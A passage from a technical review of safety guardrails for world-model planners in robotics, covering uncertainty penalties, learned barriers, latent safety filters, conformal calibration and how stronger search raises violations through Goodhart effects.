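$$J_c(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\beta\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],$$

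where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ depends on how large long-run costs can be. A planner that keeps the right-hand side below its limit also keeps the true expected cost below it. Because the bound holds for every policy, it holds for whichever one the search finds, however long the search runs.

Such a $u$ is hard to find. For problems with a finite number of states, Ma and colleagues derive one from $n$, the number of times the agent has tried an action in a state. On their 64-state test problem with four actions, $u$ is about $\sqrt{79/n}$ at 95% confidence. The error it bounds cannot exceed 1, so $u$ provides no information until $n$ reaches 80, and $n$ must reach about 7,900 before $u$ falls to 0.1. For larger problems, they replace this $u$ with $\kappa$ times an uncertainty estimate from an ensemble of networks, which gives no guarantee. Their method, CAP, raises $\kappa$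 after an episode whose true cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when the cost is below the limit.

CAP was tested on HalfCheetah with a speed limit and on a car-racing game in which no wheel may skid. Both planners use constrained CEM. Reward and cost are averages over the last ten training episodes, and the violation columns show how many episodes exceeded the limit over all of training.

| Planner | HalfCheetah reward | Cost (limit 152) | Violations in 100 episodes | Car-racing reward | Cost (limit 0) | Violations in 200 episodes |
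|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM without constraint | 2,331 | 344 | 79 | 40.3 | 202.1 | 194 |
| $\kappa=0$ | 1,588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |
| $\kappa=0.1$ | 1,774 | 180 | 70 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 |
| $\kappa=1$ | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 |
| $\kappa=10$ | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52 |
| Adaptive $\kappa$ | 1,456 | 144 | 2 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |

On HalfCheetah, the constraint alone ($\kappa=0$) made the violations smaller but no less frequent. Safe plans were available, since the planner with $\kappa=10$ kept its cost at 5. The most likely explanation is that the learned model underestimated the cost of fast plans, and the search favoured those plans because they earned more reward. A penalty on uncertainty removed nearly all the violations. These counts come from training, while the model was still improving, and Ma and colleagues used one search budget per task.

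### A learned barrier at two sample counts

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) comes closest to varying search and counting violations. Younger trains a JEPA world model on recorded episodes from PointGoal1 and PointGoal2. In PointGoal1, the robot moves among 8 hazards in a 3 × 3 m area. PointGoal2 has 10 hazards and 10 vases in a 4 × 4 m area, and touching a vase also counts as a violation. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends at the first violation, so the violation rate is the share of episodes that end in a violation.

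The guardrail is a control barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may approach danger. A network $\hat d(z)$ learns to predict the distance from a latent to the nearest violation. With a safety margin $\epsilon$ and $h(z)=\hat d(z)-\epsilon$, every planned step has to satisfy

$$h(\hat z_{t+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(\hat z_t),\qquad \alpha=0.05 .$$

The robot may therefore use up at most 5% of its remaining clearance per step. If it is 0.6 m from a hazard and the margin is 0.2 m, then $h$ is 0.4 m. Over ten steps, $h$ can fall no lower than about 0.24 m, which keeps the robot at least 0.44 m from the hazard. A ten-step plan that ends 0.3 m away fails the test even though it hits nothing. Latent safety filters use related functions to override single actions instead of constraining the whole plan.

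Younger compares MPPI and CEM with successive convex programming (SCP). SCP starts from the better of its previous plan and the result of a small MPPI search with 512 sequences in each of 6 rounds. It replaces the model and the barrier with linear approximations around that plan, solves the simplified problem and repeats this up to 40 times. To match SCP's computing time, the MPPI and CEM baselines draw 65,536 sequences per round, 128 times as many as the small MPPI search. They use about 393,000 rollouts per plan, compared with 9,000 in many of the earlier experiments. Both baselines rank every sequence that fails the barrier below all those that meet it.

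In the main comparison, SCP violated a constraint in 21% of episodes and each baseline in 25%. The baselines were no safer despite using more samples, but the difference in violation rates is not significant. The next table gives SCP's violation rate minus each baseline's, in percentage points with 95% intervals. The smoothness bound limits how sharply the networks' outputs can change with their inputs.

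| Setting | Episode pairs | SCP minus MPPI | SCP minus CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison, 10 steps | 240 | −3.8 (−9.0 to +1.5) | −3.3 (−8.4 to +1.7) |
| Tighter smoothness bound | 240 | +1.7 (−4.0 to +7.3) | +3.8 (−1.7 to +9.2) |
| No smoothness bound | 240 | +1.7 (−3.8 to +7.1) | +1.7 (−3.6 to +7.0) |
| All of the above | 720 | −0.1 (−2.8 to +2.5) | +0.7 (−2.2 to +3.5) |
| PointGoal1, 10 steps | 30 | −16.7 (−29.7 to −3.2) | −10.0 (−21.4 to +1.0) |
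| PointGoal1, 20 steps | 30 | −3.3 (−15.4 to +6.9) | −3.3 (−15.4 to +6.9) |
| PointGoal1, 30 steps | 30 | +3.3 (−8.3 to +16.7) | +3.3 (−8.3 to +16.7) |

Over all six 10-step models, the planners were equally safe. The large difference from MPPI in the fifth row is five episodes out of 30, and it is the only one of 20 such differences at single margins whose interval excludes zero.

This comparison changes both the search method and the number of samples. Running the same baseline at both budgets, here on PointGoal1, isolates the effect of the number of samples. The 10-step rows cover 120 episodes each, and the other rows cover 30 each. At 20 and 30 steps, the returns for the larger budgets are calculated from SCP's mean return and the reported differences.

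| Horizon | Sequences per round | MPPI violations | CEM violations | MPPI return | CEM return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 23% | 18% | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 65,536 | 24% | 26% | 1.15 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 512 | – | – | 2.07 | 2.58 |
| 20 | 95,040 | – | – | 1.69 | 1.41 |
| 30 | 512 | – | – | 1.59 | 1.22 |
| 30 | 120,000 | – | – | 1.13 | 1.28 |

CEM's rise from 18% to 26% is about nine more failed episodes. If we ignore the pairing of episodes, the 95% interval for the rise runs from about −2 to +18 points, so it may be due to chance. On PointGoal2, the extra samples barely changed the violation rates. Younger found too few violations at the longer horizons to compare the planners' safety there. The fall in CEM's return at 20 steps, from 2.58 to 1.41, looks like overoptimization of the learned reward, but it is based on 30 episodes and has no reported interval.

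The 128-fold increase in samples also strengthened selection less than its size suggests. At both budgets, the baselines keep the best eighth of the sequences, which applies about $\log 8\approx2.1$ nats of selection per round. Extra samples mostly make the average of the elites more precise. But when that average fails the barrier, the planner executes the single best sequence it sampled. Under the simple error model from the first section, that sequence would look $3.0\sigma$ too good with 512 samples and $4.3\sigma$ with 65,536.

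### Undetected violations and missing safe plans

A planner can violate a constraint because the model wrongly predicted that a plan was safe, or because the planner found no safe plan and executed one predicted to be unsafe. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes incorrect predicted futures from unsafe choices among them. The violation goes undetected only in the first case, and a total violation rate doesn't separate the two.

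Younger separates them by checking whether any plan in the ten steps before a violation had failed the barrier. For each planner, 93% to 98% of violations came after such a warning. SCP's robot violated a constraint within ten steps after 0.04% of plans that met the barrier and 3% of plans that failed it. The gap was similar for MPPI and CEM, so the learned barrier was a good monitor for all three planners. In the main comparison, between a fifth and a quarter of all three planners' episodes still ended in a violation, mostly because the robot had no fallback when its best plan failed the barrier.

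Violations without a warning were rare. In 720 episodes per planner, SCP had 12. The two baselines had 5 and 6 with 512 sequences per round and 7 and 13 with 65,536, so their combined total rose from 11 to 20 as the budget grew. Overoptimization would cause an increase, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time even if the larger budget had no effect.

These counts probably understate undetected violations. If one plan fails the barrier and the next nine meet it, a collision during the last one still counts as warned. A plan can also fail the barrier by approaching a hazard too fast, even if the model predicts no contact. And a warning may come only after an undetected mistake, when plans the model rated as safe have already brought the robot to a place it can't safely leave.

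A warning can also occur when a safe plan exists but the planner fails to find it. MPPI and CEM can't distinguish this from a case where no safe plan exists. But when SCP converges to a plan that still violates the barrier, this suggests that no nearby plan satisfies it. The next table shows how often SCP converged to such a plan at different safety margins, along with its violation rate in 30 episodes and the 95% interval for that rate.

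| Task | Margin | Violations | No safe plan nearby, share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0 m | 57% (39–73%) | 1% |
| PointGoal1 | 0.5 m | 7% (2–21%) | 12% |
| PointGoal2 | 0 m | 37% (22–54%) | 0% |
| PointGoal2 | 0.2 m | 13% (5–30%) | – |
| PointGoal2 | 0.5 m | 43% (27–61%) | 26% |

On PointGoal1, a wider margin made the robot much safer but lowered its return. On PointGoal2, a margin of 0.2 m helped, but at 0.5 m the violations came back. With the 0.5 m margin, the zones that the robot had to avoid around the 20 objects would cover about 36 m² if they didn't overlap, more than twice the 16 m² area. The robot often had no acceptable plan and executed an unacceptable one. A margin can make up for errors in the predicted distance, but one that leaves too little free space replaces undetected violations with cases in which the planner finds no safe plan.

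Too little sampling was probably not the main cause of the warned violations. If safe plans had usually existed and the smaller search had missed them, 128 times as many samples should have reduced the violation rate. This reasoning applies to a robot with two controls and a ten-step plan, where the planner chooses 20 numbers. A robot arm with more joints might well need the extra samples.

### Why these data do not give a budget curve

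Each baseline ran at only two sample counts, so a peak between them could have gone unnoticed, as in Zhang and Li's experiments. The number of rounds stayed at six, although extra iterations did the most damage in the experiments on DINO-WM. A study of optimization pressure would also have to raise the number of rounds or keep a smaller share of the samples.

With 30 episodes per configuration, the confidence interval for a 13% violation rate is 5% to 30%. Undetected violations occur in only about 1% to 2% of episodes, so measuring a change in their rate takes far more episodes than Younger ran.

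Younger trained a separate world model for each planning horizon, on recorded sequences of matching length, so the drop in violations at 20 and 30 steps may come from the longer plans or from the different models. Younger also trained only one model for each combination of task, smoothness bound and horizon, so there is no way to estimate how much the results would vary between training runs.

The setup was also easier than planning from camera images, because the barrier network learned from the robot's lidar measurements of the distance to hazards. No run used the true dynamics and true distances with the same search settings, so the number of violations with a perfect model is unknown.

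## Safety filters with uncertainty margins

Younger's robot had no fallback when its plan failed the learned barrier. A safety filter checks the planner's next action and, if it fails, switches the robot to a backup policy. Recent filters also keep a margin for errors in the world model, which is a reason to expect them to withstand intensive search better than most learned guardrails.

### Detecting failures before they happen

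Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such a filter on the latents of a world model. They labelled recorded images as failures or not and trained a classifier $\ell(z)$ to give negative values to the latents of failures. The classifier alone would react too late. If a robot yanks an open bag of sweets up by the closed end, the sweets will spill even if the robot stops before the first one falls out. The filter therefore also uses a safety value, defined by

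$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(\hat z')\Big\},$$

where $\hat z'$ is the latent that the model predicts after action $a$. The value is the lowest $\ell$ the robot will encounter if it always takes the safest action. If $V(z)<0$, the model predicts failure whatever the robot does. Control engineers call this calculation Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis. Nakamura and colleagues approximate it by reinforcement learning on the model's rollouts, which also produces the backup policy. At each step, the filter allows the proposed action only if the predicted next latent has a value above a small threshold.

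In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier flagged only the last step, step 28. Over 50 trials, the filter cut failures from 36% to 20%. On a real arm, a policy trained on bad demonstrations spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. The filter did not prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer than the bags in the training data.

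### When the model predicts an escape

The safety value takes a maximum over actions, which is itself a search. If the model wrongly predicts that one action leads to safety, the maximum selects that action and the filter treats the robot's state as recoverable. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show this with a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The training data did not show the car entering one of the forbidden areas. The model predicted that a car driving into that area would jump to a safe position outside it, so a filter based on these predictions would not stop the car.

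After the jump, the predicted latent looks normal, so a novelty check on the latent would miss the error, as it did for Tian and colleagues. Seo and colleagues instead check each transition. Five or ten small networks predict the next latent from the current latent and the action, and a score $u$ measures how much they disagree beyond the random variation each one expects. The filter then replaces $\ell(z)$ with

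$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Uncertainty above $\epsilon$ now counts as a failure, just like a toppled block, and the backup policy learns to avoid both.

Conformal calibration sets such a threshold by scoring $n$ held-out cases and taking the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score. A new case drawn in the same way as the held-out ones then has a score at or below the threshold with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

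Seo and colleagues calibrate $\epsilon$ on ordinary recorded transitions, so the guarantee only limits how often the filter rejects familiar transitions, and the filter could still accept many unfamiliar ones.

They tested the filter on a simulated arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. One task policy was trained with reinforcement learning, and the other was a diffusion policy trained to imitate safe demonstrations.

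| Task policy | Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Safety value only | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Reinforcement learning | With uncertainty | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Diffusion policy | None | 44% | 4% | 0% |
| Diffusion policy | Safety value only | 51% | 7% | 9% |
| Diffusion policy | With uncertainty | 15% | 28% | 38% |

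The uncertainty term reduced failures with both policies, but the robot left more trials unfinished. When a real arm replayed 50 recorded Jenga failures, the tower fell in 82% of replays with the plain filter and 8% with the uncertainty term.

Treating uncertainty as a constraint also worked better than penalizing it. A third policy, trained with a penalty on uncertainty, failed in 63% of block trials, and adding the filter cut this to 26%.

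### Correcting the value from observed errors

As on Wall, the networks in an ensemble can all make the same wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrated this by adding a slippery zone where the simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's disagreement stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. But the distance between the predicted latent and the latent of the next real image rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone.

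Their filter uses this distance. It sets a radius $q$ from the errors observed so far and uses the lowest safety value within that radius of the prediction:

$$\bar V(\hat z)=\min_{\|z-\hat z\|\le q} V(z).$$

When errors exceed the radius, the filter widens it, up to a limit set by conformal calibration. In a simulated task where an arm had to move a globe past a vase, this filter had the fewest failures when the world model had only its natural errors. When Cao and Bansal delayed the images or changed the model's time step, Seo and colleagues' filter had fewer failures but often stalled. On a real arm with delayed images, the new filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best alternative.

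The statistical guarantee is weak. With the settings of the simulated arm task, it allows the error to exceed the radius in up to 47% of the steps in a 100-step episode. The filter also cannot react until it has observed an error.

### Checking physical constraints

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel et al., 2026) replaces the learned safety value with a geometric check. The system parks simulated vehicles using LeWM with frozen weights. One added network converts predicted latents into the vehicle's future positions and headings, and another marks the unsafe area in the current image. The system can then calculate whether a plan would cause a collision, take the vehicle out of the workspace or fold a trailer against its tractor.

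To allow for prediction errors, the system surrounds each predicted path with a tube of possible positions and headings. The tube's width comes from conformal calibration on 1,000 recorded trajectories, each scored by its largest scaled error at any step. A plan passes only if every position and heading in the tube is safe and the vehicle could still brake safely. If only the first part of a plan passes, the system keeps that part and replaces the rest with braking.

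Kim and colleagues ran 96 parking tasks in each of three settings, using both the shield and the tube. They observed no violations in the 288 trials, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1%. The vehicle parked in 84%, 82% and 99% of trials in the three settings. Without the shield, 34% of tractor-trailer trials were unsafe. With the shield but no tube, violations occurred in two of the three settings. The tube accounts for errors in predicted motion but not for mistakes in the marked unsafe area.

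### Why calibration can fail under search

A conformal guarantee applies to new cases drawn the same way as the calibration cases. Kim and colleagues calibrated on recorded actions of experts and controllers, but the vehicle executes a plan chosen by searching over 960 to 3,840 candidates, depending on the setting. They note that the guarantee does not cover all the candidates at once, and that applying it to the selected plan requires a further assumption.

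To see how a safety margin can fail, suppose a filter predicts each plan's clearance from a hazard. On ordinary plans, the prediction error is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 10 cm. The prediction overstates the clearance by less than 16.4 cm in 95% of cases, so the filter requires a predicted clearance of at least 16.4 cm. The planner samples $N$ versions of a shortcut, all of which touch the hazard, and their prediction errors are independent. A safe detour exists but is slower, so the planner takes any shortcut that passes the filter.

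| Shortcuts sampled | Chance that one passes, 16.4 cm margin | Chance that one passes, 35.8 cm margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.02% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.3% |
| 300 | nearly 100% | 5% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 40% |

The calibration is correct, since each shortcut has only a 5% chance of passing. But a planner that samples 300 shortcuts will almost certainly find one that passes, and any that passes has an error larger than the margin. The executed plan therefore comes from the 5% of cases that the guarantee does not cover.

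An engineer could instead calibrate on the plans that the planner selects. The engineer would run the planner with the filter from many starting points in a simulator, execute each selected plan and measure its error. With 300 shortcuts, 95% of the selected plans would have errors below 28.1 cm. Raising the margin to that value would still let a shortcut through 53% of the time, because the planner would select from the plans that pass the new margin. The engineer would have to recalibrate and check again.

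A more direct fix is to execute all 300 candidates from each starting point and calibrate on the largest error among them. This gives the 35.8 cm margin in the table and limits the failure rate to 5%, whichever candidate the planner chooses. The guarantee still holds only for the search budget used in calibration. With 3,000 candidates, the same margin fails 40% of the time. The guarantee also requires that the margin not affect which plans the planner samples, so it does not hold if the filter influences each iteration of CEM.

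The adaptive method that Cao and Bansal use partly avoids this problem, because it learns from the errors of executed actions. Its bound on the average miss rate holds however the planner chooses actions, as long as the upper limit on the radius is removed. But the misses could still occur when the robot is closest to a hazard. With the limit, the guarantee again assumes that new trajectories resemble the calibration trajectories, and Cao and Bansal warn that the filter's recovery actions can break this assumption.

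The filter's position also affects how many chances the planner has to find a mistake in the filter. The planner gets one chance per step if the filter checks only its final choice and brakes after a refusal. It gets many more if it screens every candidate, as in JEPA-Shield, or samples again after each refusal.

### What a stricter filter costs

A wider margin also blocks more safe actions. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured this in a simulated maze where a ball must avoid the walls and a block that appears only in the camera images. They grouped recorded transitions into cells with similar latents and actions. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse every safe action in a cell that contains a hazard. They call the fraction of safe actions in such cells the overlap.

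They compared three latents: the planner's own, one trained jointly on prediction and safety labels, and one from a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. On each latent, they used a classifier as the filter, calibrated to accept at most 2% of hazards on average.

| Latent | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
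| Planner's own | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| Jointly trained | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision, compared with 7% when the filter used the separate encoder. The runs to the goal with that encoder used a slightly stricter classifier, which refused 19% of safe actions. A guardrail on a good safety latent therefore need not reduce task performance much.

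The table also shows calibration failing on a subset of hazards. The filter on the planner's latent meets its 2% target over all hazards but accepts 15.3% of those caused by the block, because the latent does not represent the block. If most of the hazardous actions a planner proposed involved the block, the filter's miss rate would be closer to 15%.

Tightening the calibration can make the filter refuse many more safe actions. The simplest correction for a planner that gets ten times as many attempts is to lower the target from 2% to 0.2%. This would raise the share of safe actions refused from 30% to 67% on the planner's latent and from 16% to 28% on the separate encoder's latent.

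None of these experiments varied the planner's search budget with the filter in place. Mootz and colleagues used one CEM planner with 300 samples and a horizon of five actions. They calibrated on random actions and left calibration on the planner's own proposals to future work. Kim and colleagues used a different search budget in each parking setting but did not compare budgets on the same tasks. The other three teams tested their filters on human operators, recorded actions and trained policies, none of which use a planner's search to choose actions at run time.

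## What curve shapes would show about a guardrail

The earlier experiments varied search by samples, iterations, temperature or plan length. Bakshi and Bose treat temperature, sample count and the share of elites as a single optimization budget, which suggests plotting all the curves on one axis of optimization pressure, measured in nats. The conversion is rough, since best-of-n and RL needed very different KL divergences to reach the same gold score, but it shows how much some similar-looking budgets differ.

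### From samples and iterations to nats

A planner that draws 9,000 plans and executes the best one applies about 8.1 nats of optimization pressure, by the best-of-n formula. CEM usually splits the same 9,000 samples into 30 rounds of 300 and keeps the top tenth of each round. Suppose each round could sample exactly from the previous round's top tenth, without fitting a Gaussian. Restricting a distribution to its top tenth makes every surviving plan ten times as likely, which is a divergence of $\log 10\approx2.3$ nats. After 30 rounds, only the top $10^{-30}$ of the original distribution would remain, and the pressure would be $30\log 10\approx69$ nats. Best-of-n would need more than $10^{30}$ samples to apply the same pressure.

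Real CEM refits a Gaussian, which changes this figure. If the planner keeps a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each number $j$ in the plan, and started from $\mu_{0,j}$ and $\sigma_{0,j}$, the divergence from the start is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac12\sum_j\left[\frac{(\mu_j-\mu_{0,j})^2}{\sigma_{0,j}^2}+\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_{0,j}^2}-1-\log\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_{0,j}^2}\right].$$

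The first term measures how far the mean has moved, and the others measure how much the distribution has narrowed.

In a simple case, the plan is a single number and its predicted cost falls linearly as the number grows. The top tenth of a standard normal distribution has a mean of 1.75 and a standard deviation of 0.41, so the first refit adds 2.0 nats of divergence instead of 2.3. Each later step is 0.41 times as long as the one before because the distribution keeps narrowing, so the mean can move at most 3.0 starting standard deviations in total. The best of 9,000 independent samples from the starting distribution would lie further out, at 3.8 on average. Yet after 30 rounds of refitting the divergence is 31 nats, of which only 4.4 come from the shift in the mean.

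With more numbers in the plan, the total can also far exceed 69 nats. Suppose a plan has 25 two-component actions, or 50 numbers, and the predicted cost falls equally fast in all of them. Each number's standard deviation then shrinks by less than 1% per round, so the steps stay long. After 30 rounds, the mean has moved 47 standard deviations and the divergence is about 1,100 nats. No real cost keeps falling that far, but the same settings can produce very different pressures. With a full covariance matrix, 30 elites leave at least 21 of the 50 directions with no spread, and the divergence is infinite.

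An experimenter should therefore compute the divergence from the planner's logged means and standard deviations, and report the shift in the means and the narrowing of the standard deviations separately. The ideal figure of $K\log(N/M)$, for $K$ rounds that keep $M$ of $N$ samples, is still useful for comparing published experiments because it can be computed from their settings alone.

### A guardrail that is right 99% of the time

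Suppose a guardrail screens plans, and 1% of those it passes are unsafe. The safe plans' task scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The unsafe plans' scores are also normally distributed, but their mean is 1, perhaps because the shortest route runs past the hazard. The planner draws $N$ plans that pass the guardrail and executes the one with the highest score.

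With $\pi=0.01$ the unsafe share, $f_u$ the density of unsafe scores and $F$ the cumulative distribution of all scores, the probability that the executed plan is unsafe is

$$P_N=N\int \pi f_u(s)\,F(s)^{N-1}\,ds .$$

For an unsafe plan with score $s$ to win, one of the $N$ plans must be unsafe and have that score, and the other $N-1$ must all score lower.

The table also covers two variants. In one, safe and unsafe plans have the same distribution of scores. In the other, the unsafe scores have the same mean and standard deviation as the safe ones but follow a rescaled Student $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose heavier tails make extreme scores more common.

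| $N$ | Nats | Unsafe plans score higher | Same scores | Heavier tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 3.4% | 1% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 7.8% | 1% | 1.3% |
| 300 | 4.7 | 10.8% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 14.8% | 1% | 5.7% |
| 9,000 | 8.1 | 24% | 1% | 28% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 48% | 1% | nearly 100% |

The guardrail is equally accurate in every cell, but the cells differ in whether its mistakes have high task scores. The last column is the most misleading because an experiment that stopped at 100 samples would probably find no change, but by 9,000 samples this guardrail does worse than the one whose mistakes score higher on average.

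All three columns follow from $p(s)$, the share of unsafe plans among those that score exactly $s$. $P_N$ is the average of $p(s)$ over the winning scores. The winning score rises with $N$, so the curve of violations against search follows $p(s)$ from the middle of the score distribution to its upper end. In the first case, each additional standard deviation of winning score multiplies the odds of a violation by $e\approx2.7$.

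MPPI gives an even simpler curve in that case. It weights a plan by $e^{\eta s}$, where $\eta=1/\lambda$, and with unlimited samples the violation rate $P$ among the weighted plans satisfies

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\eta .$$

While violations are still rare, $\eta$ is about $\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, so the log odds rise linearly with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. At 8.1 nats, this gives a rate of 31%, compared with 24% for best-of-n.

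For CEM, the violation rate depends on the refitting. If scores stayed normally distributed arbitrarily far out, 30 ideal rounds would raise the rate to 99.9%. The one-number search that stops at 3.0 standard deviations would execute a plan with an 11% chance of a violation. So with the same guardrail, 9,000 samples could give a violation rate of 11%, 24% or 99.9%, depending on how the planner uses them.

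### How tails decide the outcome

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyze it using a measure $M=G+\xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is an independent error. They keep only the top fraction $\alpha$ of options by $M$ and study how $G$ changes as $\alpha$ shrinks.

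If $G$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential tail, the average of $G$ rises to a plateau. The guardrail behaves the same way if safe and unsafe scores both have exponential tails, with the unsafe scores shifted up by one standard deviation. Far into the tail, $p(s)$ is then constant, and the violation rate levels off at 2.7%. If the error follows a power law, which has a much heavier tail, the average of $G$ rises and then falls back to its value without selection. In a numerical example with a log-normal error, the average of $G$ rose a second time, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that this computation may be unreliable.

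For power-law errors, one suggested rule is to select at least the top fraction given roughly by $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between measure and goal over all options. A correlation of 0.99 would allow selecting the top 14%, or about the best of seven plans. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is approximate and covers only one kind of error, but it shows that a high overall correlation can still be too low to justify strong selection.

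In these examples the error is independent of $G$, so at worst the selection becomes useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the error has a heavier tail for worse values of $G$. The average of $G$ then falls without limit, even though the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every value of $G$. A guardrail could have such errors if its training data contained few bad accidents, making its predictions least reliable where the consequences were worst.

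Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. When goal and error are jointly normal with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, raising the threshold on $M$ by 1 eventually changes the average goal by

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}.$$

This ratio is positive whenever the goal varies more than the error, which is the case they study. Otherwise it can be negative. With $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, it is −0.25, so selection harms the goal from the start. A joint normal distribution can therefore produce a steady rise or a steady fall but not a peak. In another of their examples, an error with a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster because of how the error depends on the goal. Tail weight alone is therefore not enough to rank guardrails by risk.

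A KL penalty can fail against heavy-tailed errors, as described earlier, but it works better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that, in this second case, weakening the penalty makes the true value arbitrarily high. A policy that exploits a heavy tail can stay close to its starting distribution, with little change in its violation rate. Its average damage can still rise sharply, because one very rare accident may be severe enough to dominate the average. A KL limit therefore protects against frequent violations better than against rare disasters.

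Light tails don't guarantee safety either. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the scores of two open-source reward models looked light-tailed on most of the sampled text, although Gao and colleagues had found overoptimization with reward models of the same general kind. The paper attributes the difference to dependence between error and true value. In its example, true values are standard normal, and the proxy is exact except for options with true values between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every true value. Yet as the threshold on the proxy rises, the average true value returns to zero, because mediocre options with large positive errors outnumber the excellent ones. A planner would face the same problem if its model were accurate for familiar plans and noisy for unfamiliar ones.

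### Turning points as changes of direction

Tails describe which plans win but not how a search reaches them. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains turning points with geometry. It represents each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to the direction in which its return rises fastest.

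A search that climbs the proxy reward as steeply as possible starts inside the solid and moves in a straight line. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true return rises along this line. When the search hits a face, it has to turn and follow that face. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true return.

In two dimensions, let the proxy point straight up and the true reward point 45° to the right of it. Each unit of movement upward raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by 0.71. Suppose the search then hits a wall that leans to the left and can only continue by moving 0.8 left for every 0.6 up. Each unit of movement along the wall raises the proxy by 0.6 and lowers the true reward by 0.14. The proxy improves throughout, but the true reward peaks where the search hits the wall.

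Karwowski and colleagues tested pairs of true and proxy rewards in small simulated environments, such as grids and random decision problems. The true return rose and then dropped in 19.3% of their experiments. Agents that gave less weight to later rewards had milder drops. Their early-stopping rule requires an upper bound $\theta$ on the angle between the two rewards. It stops optimization when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below $\sin\theta$ times its steepest possible gain. In the example, $\sin45°$ is 0.71 and the gain along the wall is 0.6, so the search stops at the wall. The rule prevented every drop but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

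A limit on the predicted guardrail cost acts as another wall for the planner. Once the search reaches the limit, it can move along it to raise the task score while keeping the predicted hazard just below the limit. If the predicted boundary crosses the real one, the search may move from safe plans to unsafe ones without any change in the predicted hazard. The comparison is loose because predicted costs are not linear in the actions. It still suggests recording the iteration at which the planner first reaches the limit, because violations may start to rise there.

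### Why violations can fall at first

A flawed guardrail can still produce a falling curve at small budgets. Suppose only 10% of sampled plans pass the guardrail from the first case above, where unsafe plans score one standard deviation higher. If no sampled plan passes, the planner has no fallback, so it executes a plan that the model correctly predicts to be unsafe.

| Plans sampled | Violation with a warning | Undetected violation | All violations |
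|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.8% | 36% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 15% | 15% |

Total violations fall steeply at first because the planner soon finds plans that pass, then rise once nearly every search finds one. Undetected violations rise throughout. An experimenter who tested 1, 10 and 100 samples would conclude that search makes the robot safer. That would be true up to 100 samples, but the total is a poor measure of the guardrail, whose mistakes would have become 33 times as frequent.

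A planner that brakes when no plan passes would avoid the first column of violations. Its total would then rise from the start.

### What each shape would support

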